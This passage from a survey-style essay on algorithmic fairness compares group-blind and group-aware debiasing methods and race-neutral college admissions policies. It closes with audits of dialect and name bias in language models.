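The last term is the probability that a customer with characteristics x has trait d. The blind price therefore contains an implicit guess about the protected trait, as *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) points out. The "discrimination-free" price replaces that guess with fixed weights that are the same for every customer. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) shows that the two prices are equal when the trait provides no further information about losses once the insurer knows x. Blindness does no harm in that case, but an insurer needs data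 on the trait to check whether the condition holds.

The correction also suggests a test for proxies, which is to add the protected attribute back into the regression and check whether a feature's weight changes. In the rating example, the proxy's weight would move from -0.3 to zero. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends this test to insurers in New York, where the state regulator requires them to show that their inputs do not act as unlawful proxies.

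Averaging out membership removes only the bias that depends on membership itself. If managers marked down everyone who wrote in a certain dialect, whatever their group, the dialect would keep its negative weight even in a model that included group membership. The correction also requires group labels for the training data, so it is a group-aware method, although the finished model does not need group labels.

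Some methods use the group attribute during training to bring the groups' selection rates closer together, but withhold it from the finished model. *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) shows that such a model can rely on an irrelevant trait that differs between the groups. The paper simulated 2,000 past hiring decisions that depended only on experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. The data also included hair length, which had no effect on hiring but was greater on average for women. An ordinary model selected people by experience and hired more men. A model trained to equalize hiring rates nearly did so, but by favoring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience and accepted some long-haired men who would not have qualified on experience alone.

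The effect also appears in real records, though more weakly. Lipton and colleagues used data on about 9,000 applicants to a computer science master's program that had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates. They simulated past discrimination by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections. The remaining information predicted gender only slightly better than chance, but training for equal admission rates still turned 43 acceptances into rejections, including those of five women whose records resembled men's. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that such a method would favor applicants in subfields that more women have historically chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over applicants in machine learning, which would put women who entered male-dominated fields at a disadvantage.

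If the inputs x completely encode the group z, withholding z from the finished model does not limit the decisions it can make. A developer can use a function g that computes z from x to rewrite any rule f(x, z) as f(x, g(x)), which makes identical decisions without reading the group field. Lipton and colleagues argue that the rewritten rule should be just as suspect under disparate-treatment law as the original.

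The paper's own analysis favors using the group attribute openly. For any given pair of selection rates, the most accurate rule ranks the people in each group by their probability of success and selects from the top of each ranking, which means setting a separate cutoff for each group. A rule that cannot use group membership can equal this accuracy only by making the same decisions. In the admissions data, the ordinary model admitted women at 71.4 percent of the rate for men. Training for equal rates raised this to 77.6 percent at most. Separate cutoffs reached 78.3 percent with the same accuracy, and almost 100 percent with accuracy less than 1 percent lower. The theorem assumes that the developer knows everyone's true probability of success, and it measures accuracy against the recorded outcomes, even if those are biased. Separate cutoffs also explicitly classify people by group, which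 many blind methods are meant to avoid.

### How blindness can reduce both accuracy and equity

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that blindness can reduce both accuracy and fairness. In their college admissions example, including variables such as race improved both equity and efficiency. They conclude that someone who cares about equity should use the same predictor as someone who doesn't, and apply the preference for equity afterwards, for example through different thresholds. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) cites several later theoretical papers that support this order.

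Suppose college applicants outside a group G can afford coaching that adds 50 points to their test scores without making them better prepared for college. A model that isn't given group membership treats a score of 1,200 the same way for everyone, although an uncoached applicant with that score is as well prepared as a coached one with 1,250. If the model is given group membership, it can learn to correct for the coaching. Its predictions then become more accurate, and a college that uses them admits more members of G.

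In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) used national health survey data on 18,000 people to train models that estimate diabetes risk from age and body mass index, with and without race and ethnicity. The model without race and ethnicity underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for White patients. It gave a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5 a risk of about 1.15 percent, but the actual rate among Asian patients with that score was close to 2 percent. Screening is generally worthwhile for people whose risk exceeds 1.5 percent, so these errors would lead nearly 14 percent of Asian patients to miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9 percent of White patients to have one they didn't need.

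These errors came from a model with only two other inputs, and a richer medical record might reduce them. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be good reasons to leave race out of medical diagnosis, such as avoiding the idea that race is a biological cause of disease, but they argue that patients in every group then receive worse care.

Kleinberg and colleagues' advice depends on the recorded outcome being the right one to predict. A diabetes diagnosis is a fairly sound target, but the managers' ratings in the earlier example are not. Adding group membership to the model that predicts those ratings would make it more accurate, but using its predictions without adjustment would restore the full gap of 0.5. The advice therefore works well when the bias is in the inputs and badly when it is in the labels, unless the later adjustment is large enough to undo the bias.

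### Why a blind method cannot guarantee a small group gap

A more general argument applies to any strictly blind method. Two worlds could have the same 1,000 loan applications and repayment records and differ only in which applicants belong to which group. A blind method would receive identical data in both worlds, so it would produce the same model (or, if training involves chance, the same distribution of models).

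Suppose a model misjudges 100 of 1,000 applicants, 200 of whom belong to a minority. If 20 of the misjudged applicants are in the minority, both groups have an error rate of 10 percent. If all 100 are, the minority's error rate is 50 percent and the majority's is zero. Without group labels, nothing in the training data distinguishes the two cases. The same argument applies to selection rates, since the selected applicants could come from both groups in proportion to their size or all from one.

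Without group labels, a developer who wants to guarantee equal rates across groups must assume something about how the groups relate to the data, except in trivial cases. A lottery selects from every group at the same rate on average, and a model that never makes mistakes has equal error rates. A model can pass name-swap tests without such an assumption by ignoring names.

A blind learner lacks information about which distinction is protected, even though real text often reveals who belongs to which group. Résumés differ by sex, for example, but also by profession, hobby and writing style. A pretrained language model may have learned which names go with which groups. But a developer who uses that knowledge to shrink a gap is using group information, so the method is no longer strictly blind.

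Estimating group membership from proxies, such as the common technique of inferring race from a person's surname and address, is also only a partial solution. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (2020) warns that if membership is estimated from inputs that don't fully identify it, estimates of the gap in error rates between groups can remain wrong however much data one collects. The paper gives a better estimator for cases where one knows the probability of membership given both the inputs and the outcome, but learning that probability normally requires some data with group labels.

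Dwork and colleagues assume a measure of how similar any two people are for the task at hand, and require a model to treat similar people similarly. This can give guarantees without naming any groups. But someone must supply the measure, which is difficult for real tasks, as Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) observe in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*.

### A guarantee that needs only the size of a group

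Hashimoto and colleagues proved a more limited guarantee that requires neither group labels nor a measure of similarity. It concerns loss, which measures how far a prediction is from the recorded answer. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, which can be low even when the loss for a minority is high. If the average is 0.05 and a group makes up 10 percent of the population, that group's average could be as high as 0.5.

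Their method, distributionally robust optimization, minimizes the highest average loss that anyone could produce by reweighting the population within certain limits. Let α be the share of the smallest group the developer wants to protect, where α is at most one-half. Everyone starts with a weight of 1. The permitted reweightings are those for which the average squared change in weight is at most (1/α - 1)². The result is:

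average loss of any group with a share of at least α ≤ highest average loss under any permitted reweighting

The bound holds because averaging the loss over one group is a form of reweighting. For a group that makes up 10 percent of the population, this raises the members' weights from 1 to 10 and lowers everyone else's to zero. No weight changes by more than 9, so the average squared change cannot exceed 81, which is the limit when α is 0.1. The group's average loss is therefore one of the averages that the right-hand side covers. If training reduces the worst case to 0.2, no group with at least a tenth of the population has an average loss above 0.2.

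This is compatible with the two-worlds argument because the same upper limit on group loss applies in both worlds. The limit holds for every sufficiently large group, including groups nobody has defined, but one group's loss may still be far below another's.

During training, the method ignores examples whose loss is below a cutoff and emphasizes those with the highest losses. *Just Train Twice* later took a similar approach. Hashimoto and colleagues tested their method on an autocomplete system trained on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They collected 1,000 responses from online workers who retyped tweets using different versions of the system, then simulated how its user base would change. In the simulation, robust training raised median satisfaction in the minority group from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70 to 85 percent, while the majority's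 figures fell only slightly. They assigned tweets to workers without regard to how the workers wrote, so the experiment is weak evidence about speakers of the dialect.

The guarantee can also be too loose to be useful. If a classifier gets 15 percent of cases wrong, one can always pick out a tenth of the population made up entirely of people it misclassifies. The worst-case error rate is then 100 percent, and the bound is uninformative about any real group. Training may also end up helping people who are hard to predict for reasons unrelated to a protected attribute. Partly for this reason, Hashimoto and colleagues call their approach unsuitable for classifiers used in lending, criminal justice or admissions.

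A more basic problem in hiring is that a bound on loss does not limit the difference in selection rates. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and half of each group is qualified. One model wrongly accepts 10 unqualified men and wrongly rejects 10 qualified women, so it selects 60 men and 40 women. Another model makes five errors of each kind in each group, so it selects 50 men and 50 women. Both models have a 10 percent error rate in each group, so any bound on error that allows one also allows the other.

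Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, examine how developers can exploit such differences between equally accurate models. Some of the alternative models they randomly generated on real datasets had smaller gaps in selection rates on new data, sometimes without any loss of performance. A strictly blind developer might produce one of these models by luck but could not recognize it.

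### Which sources of a gap a blind method can reach

A gap between groups may come from biased labels, from a feature that correlates with the group but is useless for the task, or from a real difference in the outcome the model predicts. Blind methods are much more likely to work against some of these causes than others.

They can do least about biased labels. In the rating example, every improvement in accuracy brings the model closer to the managers' ratings and the gap closer to 0.5. A perfect predictor would satisfy any bound on loss, since its loss would be zero in both groups, but it would fully reproduce the prejudice. Group labels would reveal the gap but wouldn't prove that prejudice caused it, since the work sample might have missed some real difference in performance. To find out, the company would need evidence that doesn't depend on the managers' judgment, such as sales figures.

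A blind method is most likely to work when the bias comes from a feature that is correlated with group membership but useless for the prediction. If the labels are sound and the inputs include the information that matters, such a feature adds nothing to accuracy, and ordinary training on enough data will give it little or no weight. In Lipton and colleagues' simulation, the model trained without information about sex did not use hair length, while the model trained to equalize hiring rates did. In small or skewed datasets, a useless feature may predict the outcome by coincidence, and methods that look for shortcuts can sometimes find it without group labels.

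*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) proposes that developers remove any proxy if doing so does not reduce accuracy. They could run that test without group labels, but Fagan's own example suggests how much it might miss. He imagines a bank that predicts loan defaults perfectly from whether applicants have changed their last names and how many joint bank accounts they have. When a statistician adds marital status, both features lose all their predictive power, because they mattered only as signs of divorce. A test run without marital status would still keep them, because the bank's predictions would depend on them entirely.

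Where the groups really differ in the measured outcome, closing the gap may be the wrong goal. In the diabetes data, 93 percent of Asian patients and 76 percent of White patients had a risk above the screening threshold. To screen the same share of each group, doctors would have to test White patients with a risk as low as 1 percent and turn away Asian patients with a risk above 2 percent. The problem with the blind model here is that it misestimates individual risk, which better inputs can help correct. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* proposes collecting more data about individuals in disadvantaged groups instead of hiding information about them. The more these data explain the outcome, the less group membership adds to the prediction and the more accurate a blind model becomes for everyone. An accurate blind model will still show a gap if the groups really differ.

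## What race-neutral admissions policies achieved

Selective schools and universities have tried since the 1990s to narrow racial gaps without considering applicants' race. Admissions is therefore the longest-running test of neutral substitutes, and it involves decisions about real applicants. Most of the policies recovered only a small part of the minority enrollment that explicit preferences had produced. The more ambitious ones gave up a lot of academic selectivity relative to the minority enrollment they gained.

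### What economists predicted

A college that wants a diverse class but cannot consider race has to favor some other trait that is more common among minority applicants. *Does Banning Affirmative Action Harm College Student Quality?* (Chan and Eyster, 2000) models two groups with different average qualifications competing for a fixed number of seats. In the model, an admissions office that cares about diversity can still pursue it in other ways under a ban. But the office then does best by admitting partly at random, and the class ends up less diverse and possibly less qualified.

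In *An Economic Analysis of Color-Blind Affirmative Action*, Fryer, Loury and Yuret (2006) predicted that a college seeking racial diversity without considering race would shift weight from academic traits that predict performance to social traits that stand in for race. Using data on students at several selective colleges, they estimated that replacing explicit preferences with color-blind ones would, in the short run, lower the expected performance of admitted students about as much as ignoring standardized test scores. They had no data on rejected applicants, so it is hard to know whom a different rule would have admitted.

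Zitzewitz (2025), in *The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets*, puts the prediction into a formula. Suppose a court checks whether race still helps to explain a college's decisions after accounting for applicants' other characteristics. The college passes only if

minority students admitted = sum, over everyone admitted, of the probability of being a minority student given those characteristics

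Under a race-neutral policy, a college that wants to admit more minority students must admit more people of every race who resemble minority applicants on paper. At the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in 2004–06, 0.4 percent of applicants with SAT mathematics scores of 760 or more were Black, compared with 9.1 percent of those scoring around 500. If UCLA knew only this score, a class that was 3.7 percent Black would need to average about 605. The students it admitted in those years averaged 678.

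### Chicago's neighborhood tiers

Chicago used racial quotas at its selective high schools from 1980 to 2009, then switched to considering applicants' neighborhoods. Boston and Philadelphia later adopted their own versions of this approach. Chicago rates about 800 census tracts on six measures, including family income and adult education, and sorts them into four tiers. Each school fills 30 percent of its places by applicants' scores alone and divides the rest equally among the tiers. An applicant's score, from 0 to 100, combines an entrance exam, an earlier state test and grades.

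Ellison and Pathak (2021), in *The Efficiency of Race-Neutral Alternatives to Race-Based Affirmative Action*, simulated other admissions rules using the records of 16,818 applicants for 2013–14. At Walter Payton, one of the two most selective schools, 21 percent of students would have been Black or Hispanic if scores alone had counted. The tiers raised this to 37 percent. But the class was 15 percent Black, and under the old quotas it would have been 28 percent. At Northside, the other school, the tiers admitted somewhat more Black and Hispanic students than the quotas would have.

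The main comparison was with a plan that openly added 2.9 points for Black and Hispanic applicants and 1.3 for low-income ones, just enough to match the mix of students that the tiers produced at Payton. Under that plan the average score was 98.8 and the lowest was 94.6, compared with 98.0 and 89 under the tiers. Scores alone would have given an average of 99.1, so the explicit plan lowered the average by 0.3 points and the tiers lowered it by 1.1.

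Ellison and Pathak prefer to measure the cost by the spread of scores within a school, because a school with a wide spread finds it harder to teach everyone at the right level. Their formula is

efficiency = (spread with explicit preferences - spread with scores alone) / (spread with the neutral plan - spread with scores alone)

If the explicit plan only has to match the share of Black and Hispanic students, the standard deviation at Payton is 1.29 under that plan, 2.71 under the tiers and 0.80 under neither. The explicit plan therefore raises the standard deviation by 0.49, while the tiers raise it by 1.91, about four times as much. The efficiency of the tiers is the ratio of these two increases, or 26 percent.

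Part of the problem was poor design, so Ellison and Pathak tried to improve the plan. They first reweighted the city's own tract measures. Then they added 145 other facts about each tract and used a statistical procedure to find the combination that best predicted whether a high-scoring applicant was Black or Hispanic. This index included the shares of a tract's immigrants who came from Asia and Europe, and Ellison and Pathak doubted that a court would accept it.

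| Basis for the preference | Efficiency at Payton | Efficiency at Northside |
|---|---|---|
| Current tiers | 26% | 19% |
| Three reweighted tract measures | 41% | 33% |
| Tract index built to predict race | 46% | 34% |
| The same index plus the student's own eligibility for subsidized lunch | 56% | 36% |

So even deliberately predicting race from neighborhoods left more than half of the extra loss in place. The tiers also did worse than racial quotas at admitting low-income students, for the same spread of scores. A proxy that works well in the whole population can fail among the few people a school selects. Most students from poor tracts are poor, but those with nearly perfect scores are unusual for their neighborhood and less likely to be poor.

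These estimates treat the composite score as a good measure of which curriculum suits a student. This has some support, since students who enter with scores of 99 do much better in college-level courses than those who enter with scores in the low 90s. The simulations also assume that families would apply the same way under any rule.

### How UCLA changed its process

California voters banned racial preferences at public universities in 1996 through Proposition 209, which first affected students entering in 1998. In 2006, protesters objected to the small number of Black students at UCLA, and the chancellor asked the admissions committee to switch quickly to holistic review. Readers then gave each application one overall score instead of separate scores for academics and hardship. The Black share of admitted students rose from 2.3 percent to 3.7 percent.

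Zitzewitz used application records to estimate how the old and new preferences would each have treated the 2007–09 applicants. The switch moved 3,736 places from one applicant to another, about five times as many as UCLA would have needed to move if it had simply given more places to Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants. Most of the changes were within racial groups. The admission rate for applicants with high test scores and poorly educated parents fell from 76 to 67 percent. The theory predicts this fall, because fewer than 1 percent of these applicants were Black. Among those who were Black, the rate fell from 74 to 53 percent, although there were only 65 of them before the change and 77 after.

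Judged by UCLA's own earlier preferences, the loss from the new process was roughly four to five times the loss from openly reallocating places between groups. Black applicants also had a larger advantage over otherwise similar applicants than before, so the process wasn't color-blind, though the records omit high school and intended major, which might explain some of this advantage.

A strictly color-blind rule would have lowered SAT scores even further. In Zitzewitz's simulation, admitted students average 2,011 out of 2,400 on the SAT with no racial preference. An explicit preference that makes the class 3.7 percent Black lowers the average to 2,003, and a color-blind rule that produces the same Black share lowers it to 1,867. The color-blind rule also raises the Hispanic and Native American share from 15 to 26 percent, because it favors traits that these applicants often share with Black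 applicants.

The cost ratio in that simulation is about 16, whereas Zitzewitz reports a ratio of about 3 from Fryer and colleagues, who let the college use the racial make-up of an applicant's zip code. Zitzewitz expects courts to forbid this. Under other assumptions about UCLA's preferences and who would enroll, the simulation's ratio for test scores falls to 6 or 7. The exact ratio is very uncertain, but the results from both UCLA and Chicago support the prediction that proxies are less efficient than explicit preferences.

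A formal ban on affirmative action did not make admissions at the University of California's law schools race-blind in practice. Yagan (2012), in *Law School Admissions Under the UC Affirmative Action Ban*, used 17 years of applications and adjusted for changes in who applied. The ban cut the admission rate for Black applicants from 61 to 31 percent, but the rate would have been 8 percent under the standards the schools applied to white applicants.

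### Percentage plans and holistic review

Texas guarantees admission to most of its public universities to students who graduate in the top 10 percent of their high school and meet certain other requirements. The plan doesn't mention race, but it can raise minority enrollment because the state's high schools are segregated. Marta Tienda and Sunny Xinchun Niu, quoted by The Journalist's Resource, observed that top-ranked Black and Hispanic students come disproportionately from schools where minorities are the majority. However, few students seem to have enrolled who would not have done so without the plan. *Affirmative Action and Its Race-Neutral Alternatives* (Bleemer, 2023) cites an estimate that the plan raised minority enrollment in the University of Texas system by 1.7 percent.

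Bleemer's own study covers applicants to the nine undergraduate campuses of the University of California between 1994 and 2021. It measures the effect of Proposition 209's ban on admissions by comparing academically similar students before and after it. Simple comparisons of enrollment suggest that affirmative action had raised the number of Black, Hispanic and Native American students by about 20 percent across the system and by about 60 percent at the more selective campuses. Admission decisions and admitted students' choices account for about two-thirds of those gains, and changes in who applied could explain the rest.

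From 2001 to 2011 the university favored the top 4 percent of graduates from each high school. Bleemer measured the effect by comparing students just above and just below the grade cutoff. The plan raised minority enrollment by about 4 percent at most, since some of the students it helped probably took the places of other minority students. About half the effect came from letters telling students they qualified, which prompted some to apply. In 2012 the university extended the plan to the top 9 percent but stopped sending the letters, and most campuses stopped favoring these students. The expanded plan had no measurable effect on enrollment.

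Six campuses adopted holistic review between 2002 and 2012, and Bleemer used the staggered dates to compare campuses that had switched with those that had not. Minority enrollment rose by about 7 percent at a campus that switched. Many of these students would otherwise have attended another campus, so the gain for the whole system was at most half as large. Neither holistic review nor the percentage plans noticeably increased enrollment from lower-income families, while affirmative action had raised the number of very low-income students by 7 percent.

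Bleemer suggests that the efficiency of neutral policies may matter less than their small effect on enrollment. Test scores are a disputed measure of that efficiency. *The impact of Proposition 209 and access-oriented UC admissions policies*, a University of California summary, describes research that linked applicants from 1996–99 to their degrees and later wages. After Proposition 209 banned affirmative action, minority applicants moved to less advantageous universities. Bleemer told Science News (*California’s long-standing affirmative action ban hints at what’s to come*) that these applicants' graduation rates and wages suffered, and that the white and Asian students who replaced them did not gain as much. If so, an admissions rule that maximizes test scores doesn't necessarily maximize the benefit of the education.

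### Enrollment since the 2023 ruling

Black students made up 18 percent of the last Harvard class admitted before the Supreme Court's ruling. Muir (2026), in *Black Enrollment Falls for Third Straight Year*, reports that their share fell to 14 percent in the next class, then to 11.5 percent, and then to 9.3 percent in the class that entered in fall 2026. The Asian American share rose from 37 to 43.2 percent across those three classes. Harvard now excludes students who do not report their race from the total, which raises every group's share and so cannot by itself explain the decline. The figures could still be misleading if some groups have become less willing to report their race.

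Harvard has expanded financial aid, recruited more widely and joined a program for high-achieving, low-income students. But the share of students who are the first in their family to attend college fell from 20 to 17 percent in 2026, and the share with federal grants for low-income students stayed at 21 percent.

Results elsewhere vary. Yale's Black share fell from 12 to 10 percent in 2026, while Princeton's rose from 5 to 8.4 percent. Columbia also reported a gain (Cane, 2026, *Black Freshman Enrollment Falls at Harvard and Yale*). Black and Hispanic enrollment fell again at Johns Hopkins (Wolfe, 2026, *Black and Hispanic enrollment continues to fall at Johns Hopkins University*). At almost all of the 20 selective colleges in an Associated Press count, the Black share of new students had dropped below its 2023 level (quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Black Enrollment Is Down at Selective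 Colleges*).

These before-and-after figures can't separate the effect of neutral policies from that of other changes. Harvard, for example, restored its test requirement in 2025, and its applications fell by 11 percent that year and rose by 15 percent the next. Still, the figures show that neutral measures have not so far reliably replaced explicit preferences.

### Adding weight to a proxy and taking it away

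Chicago gives a student's neighborhood more weight to change the make-up of a class. Most blind debiasing of language models instead tries to stop a name or a hobby from affecting the output. Weighting can also help or hurt a group's chances. Fagan points out that a college could suppress East Asian admissions by disfavoring a combination of traits common among East Asian applicants.

If a score measures merit fairly, adding points for a neighborhood moves the ranking away from merit. But in the earlier example of prejudiced managers, removing the weight on club membership brings the ranking closer to skill, even though the model then predicts the managers' ratings less accurately. The multiples from Chicago and UCLA are therefore not estimates of what is lost by debiasing a model.

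When proxies predict group membership almost perfectly, a preference based on them works almost as well as an explicit one, but deleting the group label removes almost none of a model's bias. Suppose a college wants to give each member of a group a bonus of b points but can only give each applicant b times the estimated probability that they are a member. By the reasoning behind the formula for the remaining gap, this moves the groups' average scores closer by only b × R². With an R² of 0.36, the college must make the bonus 2.8 times as large to get the intended change, and part of the bonus goes to applicants outside the group.

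Census tracts are weak proxies for race among Chicago's best applicants, but Tan and colleagues' résumé lines were very strong ones. A developer who trained a model on such text to equalize selection rates could probably reach the target with little loss of accuracy, but the model would in effect be using race. Ellison and Pathak cite an earlier warning by Fryer and Loury that a rule that predicts race too well is not meaningfully race-blind.

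### What carries over to training a model

UCLA's experience and Lipton and colleagues' hiring simulation suggest that developers who train a model to raise a group's selection rate should also compare results within the group, because some of its members may end up worse off.

Colleges usually know the race of many past applicants, so they can test a neutral rule on those records and adjust its weights until the class has the racial mix they want. A developer using a strictly blind method can't do this, and therefore has less control over the result than Chicago had.

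Selective admissions and ranking candidates for ten interviews are both zero-sum, because the number of places is fixed. Answering questions is not zero-sum, because a model can serve speakers of one dialect better without serving anyone else worse.

Families can see an admissions rule and respond to it. Ellison and Pathak cite evidence that some Texas families chose high schools strategically after the state adopted its plan, though they found little sign of this in Chicago. Applicants usually can't see what a hiring model rewards, so until they learn what works, tests on past résumés may predict the model's effects better than simulations predict the effects of a published admissions rule.

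## Audits of how language models read identity from text and act on it

Language models can often infer the race or sex of a text's writer or subject, even when the text never states it. Hints of identity in a text can also change a model's output. Researchers have shown both by auditing finished models, which means varying an input in a controlled way and comparing the outputs. Neither finding requires the other, since a model could recognize a dialect without changing its output, or rate a text lower for a turn of phrase without representing the writer's race.

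### Inferring identity from ordinary writing

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models comments by real Reddit users and asked for each writer's location, income, sex and other traits. The best model's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time.

Those models were asked to guess, but *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested whether models infer a user's identity unasked. The researchers generated 14,000 conversations in which a simulated user asks one of three small models for advice over six rounds. Some users mentioned only neutral things, such as bread or watching movies, while others mentioned things that stereotypes link to a group, such as miso soup or beer. The researchers then read the models' internal vectors with a probe, a simple classifier trained on introductions in which users did or did not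 state their identity.

After users discussed stereotypically Asian topics, the probe classified them as Asian in 98.8 percent of conversations with Gemma 2, compared with 7.4 percent of conversations without stereotypes. For Llama 3.1, the figure rose from zero to 24.6 percent. The probe is imperfect, and some of its readings of Gemma became more random as conversations went on, even neutral ones. But the models' writing sometimes changed too. When a user who had discussed such topics asked for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

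Direct questions would not have revealed this, because the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2 percent of answers when users asked what their race or gender was. Stating an identity did not always override the stereotypes. When users gave their gender and then discussed interests associated with another one, the probe assigned Llama's users the wrong gender up to 38.6 percent of the time. Neplenbroek and colleagues largely corrected this by shifting the model's vectors toward the stated identity. For users who had stated no identity, shifting the vectors toward "no information" worked poorly, and the models' stories and recommendations then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

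### The dialect experiments

The best-known evidence that such hints affect a model's judgments comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted a sociolinguistic technique in which listeners rate speakers from recordings in different dialects. Instead of recordings, they used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English. In one pair, "I be so happy" becomes "I am so happy".

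The researchers put each tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says [the tweet] tends to be" and measured the probability the model assigned to various adjectives as the next word. No prompt mentioned race. Since the two tweets in a pair mean the same thing, a consistent difference in the probabilities must come from the dialect. The researchers also compared 2,000 unpaired tweets from each dialect. This test is looser but more realistic, because people who write in different dialects also tend to write about different things. The two tests gave similar results across 12 models, the newest of which was GPT-4.

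The adjectives came from a series of studies, beginning in 1933, that asked Americans which traits they associated with various ethnic groups. The adjectives the models associated with African American English were closest to the 1933 answers and, on average, even more negative. When the researchers asked explicitly about African Americans, the models gave much more favorable answers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 associated African Americans with words like "brilliant" but speakers of the dialect with words like "lazy".

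Hofmann and colleagues then had the models match the writers to occupations. The models associated African American English least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. Jobs more strongly associated with the dialect tended to have less prestige, but the association explained only about 19 percent of the variation in prestige.

In two further experiments, a tweet was the only evidence in a hypothetical trial. The models convicted the defendant in 68.7 percent of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 percent when it was in standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life in prison in 27.7 percent of cases with African American English and 22.8 percent with standard English. These results show that dialect alone can change a model's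 decisions, but they don't measure how much a real legal tool would discriminate, because no court decides cases this way.

The researchers used Appalachian English and artificially garbled text to check whether the models react badly to any nonstandard text, and found that this could not explain the results. They also tested eight features of African American English separately, including "finna" for the near future and the omission of "is" and "are". Each feature evoked the stereotypes by itself, and texts with more of these features evoked them more strongly.

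### Why human feedback did not remove the prejudice

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which it trained with it. When prompts explicitly named African Americans, GPT-3.5 showed significantly weaker and more favorable stereotypes, with an average strength of -0.119 on the researchers' scale, compared with 0.135 for GPT-3. The strength of stereotypes about dialect was 0.187 for GPT-3.5 and 0.153 for GPT-3, a difference that could be due to chance. Human feedback therefore widened the gap between overt prejudice, against the named group, and covert prejudice, based on dialect. It did so by reducing overt prejudice, and there is no clear evidence that it made covert prejudice worse. Larger models showed more covert prejudice than smaller ones, although they were better at processing the dialect.

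Hofmann and colleagues attribute the result to what developers know to look for. Open racism is easy to recognize, so developers filter it out of the training text and human raters penalize it. Common human-feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by adding such examples. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 also differ in ways other than human feedback, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of that feedback.

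Human feedback could also introduce its own bias. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, then use its scores to train the language model. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models often scored text in African American Language, another name for the dialect, below equivalent text in mainstream English. The reward models were also 4 percent worse on average at predicting human preferences for such text, and they steered conversations toward mainstream English even when the user wrote in the dialect. Although preferring answers in mainstream English is different from thinking less of someone who writes in dialect, a language model trained on these scores could learn that the dialect is something to avoid.

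### Tests on other dialects and newer models

*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) extended the approach to newer models, including GPT-5 Mini. On its scale, 0 means no bias and a score near 1 means an almost perfect association. GPT-5 Mini scored 1.0 for associating German dialect texts with being uneducated, and 0.91 when it made decisions about the writers. Models also reproduced the common positive view that dialect speakers are friendly.

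The German results differ from Hofmann and colleagues' in that telling a model outright that someone speaks a dialect strengthened the association with being uneducated. A possible reason is that developers have trained models to avoid stereotypes about African Americans but have given little thought to stereotypes about Bavarians. If so, the favorable overt answers in the American study came from training specific to African Americans and may not extend to groups that developers haven't considered.

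Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models with openly available weights on judgments about housing. They used 260 sentences in four varieties of English and asked what the speaker would be like as a tenant, neighbor or roommate. For each adjective they calculated

q = log P(adjective given the dialect version) - log P(adjective given the standard version)

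with an adjustment for the length of the adjective. For negative adjectives and African American English, q averaged 0.154, which means that the dialect raised their probability by about 17 percent. All ten models showed the effect for roommates and nine did for neighbors, but it was much weaker for tenants.

The size of these effects is less convincing than their consistency. When Abdullah and Orji replaced the dialect sentences with trivial differences, such as whether a person likes red or blue, the probabilities still changed, and dialect changed them only modestly more. Dialect also raised the probability of both words in some pairs of opposites, such as "dirty" and "clean" for roommates, which is hard to read as a stereotype. The models predicted African American English much less well than standard English, so some of the effect may come from the text being unfamiliar. Like word-association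 tests, the experiment measures what a model links with a group, not what it decides.

Abdullah and Orji compared how language models respond to two Nigerian language varieties. The models produced more negative adjectives for Nigerian Pidgin, an everyday vernacular, than for standard American English, and Pidgin more than doubled the probability of "foreign" as a description of a prospective neighbor. The models produced fewer negative adjectives for Nigerian Standard English, the variety used in schools and offices, than for standard American English. A general prejudice against Nigerians can't explain both results, so the prestige of a dialect probably matters too. However, a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, and although two native speakers checked them, the sentences may not represent how Nigerians write.

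In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), models showed stronger dialect bias when they rated matched tweets in pairs than when they rated the same tweets one at a time. A hiring system that ranks candidates against each other could therefore treat dialect speakers worse than an audit of individual scores would suggest.

### What résumé audits find

Most audits of hiring signal identity with names instead of dialect. In one of the largest, Jiafu An and colleagues generated about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned experience, education and skills, and gave each a name that suggested a race and a sex. Five models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, scored the résumés from 0 to 100. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), a summary by the researchers, gives detailed results for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The last column assumes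 that an employer advances everyone who scores at least 80, about 35 percent of applicants.

| Group | Score compared with White men | Change in chance of advancing |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | +0.379 points | +1.7 percentage points |
| White women | +0.223 points | +1.4 percentage points |
| Black men | -0.303 points | -1.4 percentage points |

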